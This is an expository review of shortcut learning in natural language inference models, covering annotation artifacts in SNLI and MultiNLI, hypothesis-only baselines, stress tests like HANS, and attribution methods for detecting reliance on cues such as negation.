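# Behavioral stress tests versus attribution for detecting shortcuts in language models

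## Language inference, shortcuts and two ways to detect them

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to reach right answers by a rule that has little to do with the intended task. In a language model, the rule often depends on one feature of the text, called the cue, such as a particular word, the length of a sentence or the number of words two sentences share. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. Researchers look for such rules in two ways. In behavioral tests, they change a model's input and record its output. With attribution methods, they start from an output and try to identify which input words, training examples or internal parts of the model produced it.

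The problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s, a horse in Germany known as Clever Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

### Natural language inference and its datasets

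Much of the early evidence on language models comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

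| Hypothesis | Why the label fits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | One woman and two men make three | Entailment |
| "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | She may or may not have a family to support | Neutral |
| "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | She is selling them | Contradiction |

These sentences come from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which holds 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses, as Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions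 gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample true caption and one about the pets being on a couch as a sample false caption. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each added a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those pairs.

MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs, was built in nearly the same way but with more varied premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how the premises were taken from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, government documents and travel guides. The work involved 387 annotators.

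People who have to write many false sentences soon find a routine, and an easy one is to negate the premise. Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns left by these routines "annotation artifacts". In SNLI and MultiNLI, words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are associated with the contradiction label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyzes NLI data in which every hypothesis containing "nobody is" has that label. Gururangan and colleagues locate the fault in the distribution of the sample; the patterns don't make any individual label wrong.

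To turn such a dataset into a classifier, researchers usually fine-tune a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The standard example in this literature is BERT, a Google model from 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pre-trained it on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, largely by hiding 15% of the word pieces and training the network to fill them in. For NLI, they then fed it the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, added a single new output layer for the labels, and adjusted all the network's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% on MultiNLI, a record at the time. Because the labels are the only guidance in this second stage, the model can learn to rely on a word like "not" if it helps predict them.

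### Why the usual test set misses shortcuts

Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 SNLI pairs for development and 10,000 for testing, and kept each premise caption in only one of the training, development and test sets. A model therefore can't do well on the test by memorizing premises. But the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all three sets under the same instructions, so patterns that their writing habits produced in the training pairs also appear in the test pairs.

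Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: use the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or the location. New pictures made in the same way can't show which rule the network learned, because all three give the right answer. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects to other places, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which revealed that it had learned location.

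Half of MultiNLI's genres are missing from its training data, so a developer can test a model on "mismatched" text. This changes the source of the premises, but the same organized group of annotators wrote the hypotheses from similar prompts. The three baseline models that Williams and colleagues trained scored about equally on matched and mismatched pairs. I would not expect a negation habit to disappear when the genre changes, for example from travel guides to letters.

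An artifact is therefore different from a shortcut. The artifact is in the dataset whether or not anyone trains a model on that data, and a model that is trained on it may or may not learn the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction when they call a pattern in the data a shortcut *opportunity*.

### Three claims about the word "not"

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence. In the case of the word "not", the claims are that the word predicts contradiction in the data, that a given model's output depends on it, and that a known process inside the model produces that dependence.

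Counting is enough to establish the claim about the data. Williams and colleagues found negation in 31% of MultiNLI's development pairs, and 48% of those pairs were contradictions, against roughly a third in the corpus overall. The cue is therefore informative, but a rule that answered "contradiction" at every negation would be wrong slightly more often than right. A partial-input baseline, which is a classifier trained on only part of the input, can also establish the claim. One trained on hypotheses alone gets about 67% of SNLI right.

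Neither result shows what a model trained on whole pairs does. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, the hypothesis-only classifier is a different model. Williams and colleagues' best baseline scored about 75% on pairs with negation and 72% overall, and they concluded only that their models "may be tracking" negation. Pairs with negation could be easier for some other reason.

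To show that the output depends on "not", a researcher has to vary the word and keep the model fixed. For example, the premise "The man is asleep" entails the hypothesis "The man is not awake". If a model answers "contradiction" but switches to "entailment" when "asleep" replaces "not awake" in the hypothesis, its answer depends on the wording. One such pair is weak evidence that "not" is responsible, since the two hypotheses differ in more than one word, but a consistent result over many varied pairs would be hard to explain any other way.

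Experiments of this kind show that a model may not rely on a shortcut that exists in its training data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked SNLI examples that a simple or hypothesis-only model had got right, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, predicted the new label in at least 76% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change. The exception was neutral to entailment, at 42%. Elazar and colleagues instead replaced the premise with a random one and counted how often a model abandoned its earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so in only 47% to 82% of cases, while models fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, did so in at least 97%. Reliance on the hypothesis thus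 varies with the dataset, and a model that can use the premise may still fall back on the hypothesis when the premise is uninformative. Consistent with this, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that RoBERTa, when given uninformative premises, did worse than chance on hypotheses that lack the usual cues.

The claim about an internal process needs still more evidence, as Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) show in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They built 2,678 sentence pairs in which one word is replaced by a more general or more specific one. Holding flowers entails holding plants, but "not" reverses the direction, so *not* holding plants entails *not* holding flowers. BERT fine-tuned on SNLI correctly labeled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" and 2.2% of the pairs with it. Geiger and colleagues infer that the model ignored "not"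 in the negated pairs. Ignoring "not" is a different fault from answering "contradiction" whenever it appears, and a test designed for one may miss the other.

Further fine-tuning on negated pairs raised the score to 90%, on words the model had not seen in negated training pairs. Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the repaired model worked by finding the relation between the two swapped words and reversing it if "not" was present. They began with probes, small classifiers trained to read information off a model's internal states. The probes could recover the word relation at almost every location they tested, but a probe shows only that information is present, and the model might never use it. So while BERT processed one pair, they replaced an internal vector with the vector from the same place in its processing of another pair, and checked whether the answer changed exactly when it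 should if the model followed the procedure. After about 7 million such replacements at one location, they found four groups of examples on which the results matched the procedure perfectly. The groups are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation, but the largest held only 98 of the 2,678 examples, so the word "partially" in the paper's title is accurate. Their search could have missed larger groups.

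Language models still struggle with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent large language models repeat the same answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. The failure rate is a behavioral finding, but their explanation, that the models suppress the original answer and sometimes do so too weakly, rests on examining the models' internals.

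### Behavioral tests and attribution

A behavioral test needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a commercial system whose internals are secret. The tester can remove part of the input, edit it, or write new examples. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019) lists some simple versions, such as withholding a sentence, shuffling the word order, and replacing the nouns and verbs at random. If the score barely changes, the task as posed didn't require what the tester took away. A challenge set targets a specific shortcut with examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS, a well-known challenge set, does this for word overlap.

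A behavioral test requires the tester to suspect the right shortcut. Elazar and colleagues concede that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly on their premise swap, because a random premise seldom shares many words with the hypothesis. The tester also has to know the correct answer after the change. When Elazar and colleagues tried random premises on SNLI, the expected label, neutral, was correct in only 70% of the 50 cases they checked by hand, and they dropped the dataset.

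Attribution comes in three kinds, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, set side by side:

- Feature attribution, also called input salience, gives each input word a score for its contribution to a prediction. Some methods mask words and measure the change in the output. Others compute gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word.
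- Training-example attribution ranks the training examples by their effect on a prediction. The direct way is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare, which for SNLI would mean some 550,000 retrainings, so practical methods estimate the effect.
- Component attribution alters neurons, layers or other internal parts and measures what happens to the output. The vector swaps by Geiger and colleagues belong here.

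Feature attribution overlaps with behavioral testing. Masking a word and watching the output is a behavioral test, and it is also one of the oldest forms of feature attribution. In practice, researchers design a behavioral test around a shortcut they already suspect, while feature attribution can score every word in a sentence before anyone suspects a particular one, such as "not".

| Method | Guess about the cue | Weights or gradients | Training data | Work left to a person |
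|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or editing input | Needed, at least roughly | Not needed | Not needed, except to train a partial-input baseline | Checking the right answer after the change |
| Challenge set | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Designing and labeling examples |
| Feature attribution | Not needed | Needed for gradient methods only | Not needed | Finding a pattern in the word scores |
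| Training-example attribution | Not needed | Needed for gradient methods | Needed | Seeing what the top-ranked examples share |
| Component attribution | Usually needed, to choose inputs to compare | Needed | Not needed | Working out what a component does |

The last column matters because a reader has to identify the shortcut from a list of word scores, and readers tend to accept scores that look sensible. Researchers call scores faithful when they match what the model computed, and scores can look sensible without being faithful. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) ran four feature-attribution methods on one sentence given to a sentiment classifier. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, another gave it the lowest score, and the other two placed it in between.

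## Guessing the label without the premise: SNLI and MultiNLI

A hypothesis has no correct NLI label without a premise. "A woman is sleeping" contradicts a premise about a woman driving and follows from one about a woman taking a nap. If hypothesis wording carried no information about the labels, a classifier given only hypotheses could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MultiNLI pairs from the same genres as the training data, and 52.3% on pairs from other genres.

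The classifier was fastText, an off-the-shelf tool that records which words and pairs of adjacent words a text contains and otherwise ignores word order. Two other types of classifier gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on fastText. The nearly equal scores on the two halves of MultiNLI suggest that the cues come from the annotators, whose habits stayed the same when the genre changed.

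### Where the give-away words come from

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

The fraction compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. A word that occurs equally often with all three labels gets log 1, which is 0. If the labels are equally common, a word that occurs only in contradictions gets log 3, or about 1.1. But a word that occurs only once would also get 1.1, so Gururangan and colleagues first added 100 to every count. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 105, 100 and 100, which are nearly even. A word that occurs 1,000 times, always in contradictions, has counts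 of 1,100, 100 and 100 and keeps a high score.

The top words point to a few ways of writing a hypothesis quickly:

| Label | Typical words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "least" | Replace "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something more general, or an exact number with "at least" |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because" | Add a plausible detail, a cause or a purpose |
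| Contradiction | "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" | Negate the premise, or name an incompatible activity or animal |

"Sleeping" is useful to a hurried annotator because it contradicts nearly any activity in a photo. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found three words for sleep among SNLI's ten most common give-aways for contradiction. "Cat" is probably on the list because many of the photos show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* finds the same three habits in pairs of words. For example, "a human" is a sign of entailment, while "going to" and "is winning" are signs of neutral.

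The length of the hypothesis is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer, as one would expect if annotators add a detail to make a neutral sentence and cut words to make an entailed one. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels. A model must see both sentences to detect this overlap, and the HANS challenge set tests whether models use it as a rule for predicting entailment.

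Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The sample true caption for the two dogs contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number, and the sample neutral caption uses a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", to say why the puppies are running. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred the habits from word counts and did not watch or interview the workers.

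The five words that most strongly signal contradiction in SNLI each appear in no more than 3.2% of the contradictions. A score of 67% therefore has to come from many cues, and a behavioral test aimed at one word, such as "nobody", would cover only a small part of what a model could exploit.

### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten NLI datasets in the same year, using a neural network instead of fastText. The table shows test-set accuracy in percent, except that the MultiNLI figures come from the development set because its test labels are not public.

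| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Pairs (approx.) | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Converted from another dataset | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Converted from another dataset | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | Generated by software, labeled by people | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
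| SciTail | Made from science questions, labeled by people | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | Made by rules, labeled by people | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions, labeled by people | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | One adjective added or removed, labeled by people | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Converted from another dataset | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The baseline's relative gains were largest on the two datasets with worker-written hypotheses. It scored twice as high as always guessing the most common label on SNLI and more than half again as high on MultiNLI, compared with about a third higher on SPR. This pattern gives some support to the account of annotators' habits. The baseline beat the most common label on six datasets and tied with it on the four smallest, where the network gave that label every time. It may have had too few examples to learn from. *Asking Crowdworkers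 to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), a trial of other ways to collect hypotheses, gives the same warning about its own near-chance baselines, since its training sets were small. SICK is one of the four tied datasets, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier that negation, word overlap and similar features predict its labels well.

The baseline can also score well for reasons other than careless writing. SPR's hypotheses describe a participant in an event, and the baseline correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which anyone could do without the premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as world knowledge, a different kind of bias from a statistical accident, but those pairs still don't test inference. The baseline scored 86.6% on SPR, higher than the best published result for a model with access to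 both sentences, 80.6%.

On FN+, the cue seems to be grammaticality. Its makers replaced one word of the premise with a possible paraphrase, and bad replacements produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses to see whether the classifier's answers followed grammaticality. Among entailed hypotheses, 88% of those the classifier labeled "entailed" were grammatical, against 68% of those it labeled "not entailed". Among hypotheses that were not entailed, the figures were 38% and 20%. The classifier's answers are therefore loosely correlated with grammaticality even when the true label is held constant.

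### Easy and Hard examples

To test whether NLI models that receive the premise exploit the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only fastText classifier labeled correctly, and Hard pairs, which it labeled incorrectly. They then trained three of the better models of the time on whole pairs: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). The MultiNLI figures below are for matched genres, and those for mismatched genres are almost the same.

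| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Every model does at least 20 points worse on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that most of the models' success comes from Easy examples and that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because Easy pairs make up 67% of the SNLI test set. A model that was equally good at both kinds would get 67% of its correct answers from Easy pairs, and DAM got about 73%.

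The Hard scores count against the claim of heavy reliance. A model that had only learned to copy the fastText classifier would, by definition, score 100% on Easy pairs and 0% on Hard ones, but DAM got 69.4% of the Hard pairs right. A model could in principle get Hard pairs right without the premise, by using cues in the hypothesis that fastText missed, but only to a limited extent. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained a hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT, a far stronger model than fastText, and it reached only 70.1% on SNLI. If a classifier with that overall accuracy matched DAM's 92.4% on Easy pairs, it would get about 25% of the Hard pairs right. DAM must have used the premise for many of the others.

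Nor can one read the 23-point gap as a measure of reliance on cues, because Hard pairs may be harder for other reasons. One likely reason is doubtful labels. Suppose a worker sets out to write an entailment and the other annotators judge the result neutral. The wording still points to entailment, so the pair lands in the Hard set. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, checked 300 SNLI pairs by hand and disagreed with 7.3% of the labels. If such pairs gather in the Hard set, even a perfect reasoner would score lower there. It is also odd, if the gap reflects artifacts alone, that DAM's gap is wider on MultiNLI, where the cues in the hypothesis are weaker. (A model might fall back on weak cues more often when the premises are difficult, so this isn't decisive.)

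Changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed gives cleaner evidence, and Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa this way. In one of their pairs, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labeled them without seeing the intended answer.

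RoBERTa gave the new label for about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs. A fastText model trained on both sentences did so for 16%, so simple word features can't account for RoBERTa's score. That score is still well below RoBERTa's 91% on the ordinary test set, and much of the shortfall comes from pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The added details that mark a neutral hypothesis may have outweighed the new premise, or these pairs may simply be harder. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

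Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if a teacher hides the context, but may still learn the task properly when it is available. Based on the evidence, I think models trained on SNLI use the premise most of the time, and the hypothesis influences some of their answers.

The same distinction now comes up in tests of AI systems that judge other AI systems. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests judges that look for the error in the record of an agent's work. A cue may predict where the error is without the judge using it. The test therefore moves the cue within a record and leaves the error where it was, so only the cue can explain a changed answer.

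### What a failed baseline leaves open

A successful hypothesis-only baseline proves that the hypotheses contain information about the labels. It is tempting to draw the opposite conclusion from a failure and call the dataset clean. Feng and colleagues show why that is a mistake with an artificial version of SNLI. They add one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two words together give away the label:

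| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so the code words don't help a hypothesis-only or premise-only classifier predict the label. But a model that receives both sentences can get a perfect score by memorizing the nine combinations of code words, without understanding either sentence.

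Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in the real SNLI by giving their BERT classifier the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only classifier answered entailment, but the one given "camera" correctly answered contradiction. Several of the most similar training pairs had a child smiling at a camera in the premise and a child crying in the hypothesis.

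Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That seems a little too strong for "camera", since people who face a camera do tend to smile. But a guess about what people usually do in photos is not an inference from the premise, so a model can still get the right label here without doing the task. The example also shows how much a hypothesis-only baseline can miss when it lacks a single noun.

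The same problem affects attempts to clean a dataset by deleting whatever a baseline gets right. Gururangan and colleagues note that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue for those labels instead. The deletions also remove examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Feng and colleagues describe SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose incorrect options to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, which received the full input, then solved it easily.

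### Prompted models and familiar statements

The experiments so far involve models trained on labeled NLI pairs. A large language model can also do the task from a prompt with a few worked examples, which gives it little chance to learn the habits of one group of annotators. But it can still ignore the premise by judging whether the hypothesis is true.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, with no premise. Then they paired the hypothesis with a premise whose verb phrase they had replaced at random, keeping the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but with the verb phrase replaced, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.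 The models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.9 to 2.2 times as often when they had rated the hypothesis as true.

This compares different hypotheses, and those that a model rates as true might differ from the rest in other ways. A hand check also found that 9.6% of the altered pairs were actually entailments. McKenna and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, in which they changed the names and kept the verbs. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is still valid if Helsinki and apples replace India and rice. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", and 55.3% with random well-known names. Its answers therefore depend on names that are irrelevant to the logic. It recognized more entailments with rarer names (66.5%) than with well-known ones, which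 McKenna and colleagues take as a sign that the names trigger recall of memorized text. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge changed the results little.

The effect on test scores can be large. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its verdict from the hypothesis alone matched the correct label, and 10.8 on pairs where it didn't. As with the Hard pairs, a model that only repeated its hypothesis-only verdict would score below chance on the second group. All three models scored above chance there, but only by 8.1 (LLaMA) to 31.5 points (PaLM).

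*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this bias resembles the hypothesis-only baseline in its effect but comes from pre-training, whereas the cues in SNLI come from the labeled data. More careful annotators could reduce the cues in a new dataset, but they can't change what a model has already memorized. Researchers can control for this memorization by masking the names, which narrowed LLaMA's gap between the two groups from 57.4 points to 17.7.

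McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, toward answering "entailment" when the verb phrase in the hypothesis is more common than the one in the premise. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, followed this up with newer models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The rule often works because specific statements entail general ones (whoever whispers also talks), and general words tend to be more common. All four NLI datasets they examined, including MultiNLI, contain this pattern. A hypothesis-only baseline could detect it only in part, because it depends on comparing the two sentences.

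Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on one of these datasets and tested them on another, separating the pairs that fit the frequency rule from those that break it. For the three small models, nearly all of the improvement was on pairs that fit the rule, where the shortcut gives the right answer. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, improved from 74.0 to 85.2 on those pairs but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on pairs that break the rule. The 70-billion-parameter model hardly changed in either group. This suggests that the small models learned the shortcut, but pairs that break the rule may also be harder for other reasons. A direct test would replace words with rarer or more common synonyms while keeping the meaning the same.

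### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write data. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B premises from SNLI and nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each model. BERT, fine-tuned on the hypotheses alone, scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on those from the language models.

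The models' writing habits resemble the workers' but are more regular. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, enough for roughly one in five contradictions, and Mistral repeated "sitting on a bench" about as often. A word-counting classifier that used only ten words scored above 60% on each model's data but on SNLI barely beat always guessing the most common label. The cues also carry over from SNLI to model-written text, since BERT trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself.

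Two of Llama's strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis, "someone" and "catch", come straight from the sample neutral caption in the prompt. This is some evidence that the samples influenced the human workers too.

Bad labels don't explain the high scores. In a hand check, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI, so a dataset can have accurate labels and still let a model guess them without the premise. They do list reasons for caution. They used a single prompt and compared three models with a large pool of people. Each request was separate, so a model could not follow the advice to workers not to reuse a sentence. They also did not test whether models trained on whole pairs from this data would neglect the premise.

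Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the problem in *SEA-NLI*. They used GPT-5.2 to write pairs about Southeast Asian culture, and a pilot again turned up words that gave away the label. They banned those words, along with simple negation, hedges such as "might" and large differences in length. They also discarded pairs that two existing kinds of classifier could solve, and had native speakers review the 2,160 that remained. Finally, they tested two Gemma chat models on the hypotheses alone. The models scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

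That conclusion doesn't follow, because they appear to have prompted the Gemma models without training them. The paper describes no training on hypotheses and reports testing such chat models "zero-shot", with instructions only. Its scores for whole pairs in this check also match its zero-shot results almost exactly. A hypothesis-only baseline learns from thousands of labeled examples that, say, "sleeping" goes with contradiction. A prompted model gets no labeled examples from the dataset, so it can't learn the dataset's cues, however strong they are.

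A simpler explanation for the low scores is that "neutral" is a reasonable answer to almost everything when there is no premise. The paper reports weighted F1, which penalizes a model for overusing one label. On a set with equal numbers of the three labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would score about 17%. Another of the paper's checks gives more reason for doubt, because a rule based only on the length of the hypothesis scored 54% on the harder third of the dataset, though Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to a surplus of entailments there.

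The obvious remedy is to train a classifier on the hypotheses in one part of SEA-NLI and test it on the rest. If the classifier succeeded, that would show that some of the cues had survived. We would learn little from a failure because SEA-NLI has so few pairs, a limitation it shares with the four smallest datasets in the survey by Poliak and colleagues.

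## Test sets aimed at a suspected rule: the 2018 stress tests and HANS

Hypothesis-only baselines cannot detect cues that involve both sentences, such as the number of words they share. Challenge sets can target those cues and directly test the model being evaluated.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues published an early collection of such tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). They first read 100 MultiNLI pairs that a leading model had labeled wrongly. They blamed 29% of the errors on word overlap, meaning that the model tended to answer "entailment" when the sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. They blamed negation words for 13%, and antonyms, numbers, length and bad grammar for 3% to 5% each. They found no obvious cause for 26%.

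Reading errors this way produces only guesses about their causes, because a model can get a high-overlap pair wrong for some other reason. Naik and colleagues therefore wrote programs that generate large sets of pairs for each suspected weakness, and tested six pre-BERT models on them. The table shows percent accuracy on matched genres, where random guessing would score 33%.

| Test | How the program makes a pair | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
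|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | No change | 70.5 | 63.5–74.2 |
| Antonyms | Replace one word of a sentence with its opposite, and pair the result with the original | 16.2 | 6.3–36.4 |
| Numbers | Take a sentence from an algebra problem and change a number, or add "more than" or "less than" | 28.7 | 21.2–31.3 |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 53.3 | 47.2–58.3 |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 47.2 | 39.5–52.4 |
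| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 52.8 | 48.0–63.7 |
| Misspelling | Swap two adjacent letters of a word, or replace a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard | 61.6 | 51.1–68.3 |

### Which stress tests isolate a cue

Three of the tests add a statement that is always true, so the correct label does not change. For example, a premise that entails a hypothesis also entails the hypothesis plus "and true is true". Any lost accuracy must therefore come from the added words. The pairs look odd, but people who labeled samples of them agreed with the official label 91% of the time for the word-overlap test and 85% for the length test, close to the usual agreement on MultiNLI.

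The types of error are more informative than the score. Despite its name, the word-overlap test reduces overlap, because it adds words to the hypothesis that the premise usually lacks. On this test, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33–39% of all errors to 74–86% for five of the six models. The added length might be responsible, since long hypotheses are associated with the neutral label in SNLI. But wrong "neutral" answers also rose in the length test, to 44–76% of errors, and that test leaves the hypothesis unchanged. These results fit a rule that treats dissimilar sentences as neutral, but they don't show that shared words produce false "entailment" answers.

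Naik and colleagues designed the negation test around the rule that "not" means contradiction. A model that follows this rule should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on the test. Accuracy fell by 23 points on average, but wrong "contradiction" answers did not increase. The models answered "neutral" too often instead, as they did after "and true is true". A low score on a test named after a cue is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that cue. Accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower with "and false is not true" than with "and true is true", but the negated phrase is also one word longer and contains "false", so even this difference may not be due to "not".

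The antonym test comes closer to showing that shared words lead models to answer "entailment". Each hypothesis repeats its premise with one word replaced by its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Five of the six models did far worse than chance, and the sixth barely beat it. On average, 86% of the models' errors were "entailment". A failure to recognize antonyms would do little to explain why the models chose "entailment" so much more often than "neutral". However, the correct label is "contradiction" for every pair, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% without recognizing any antonyms.

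The number and misspelling tests mostly measure difficulty. A model that can't compare 350 with 750 will fail the number test whether or not it uses a shortcut. (Here too, 78% of the errors shared by two of the models were false "entailment" answers to pairs with nearly the same wording.)

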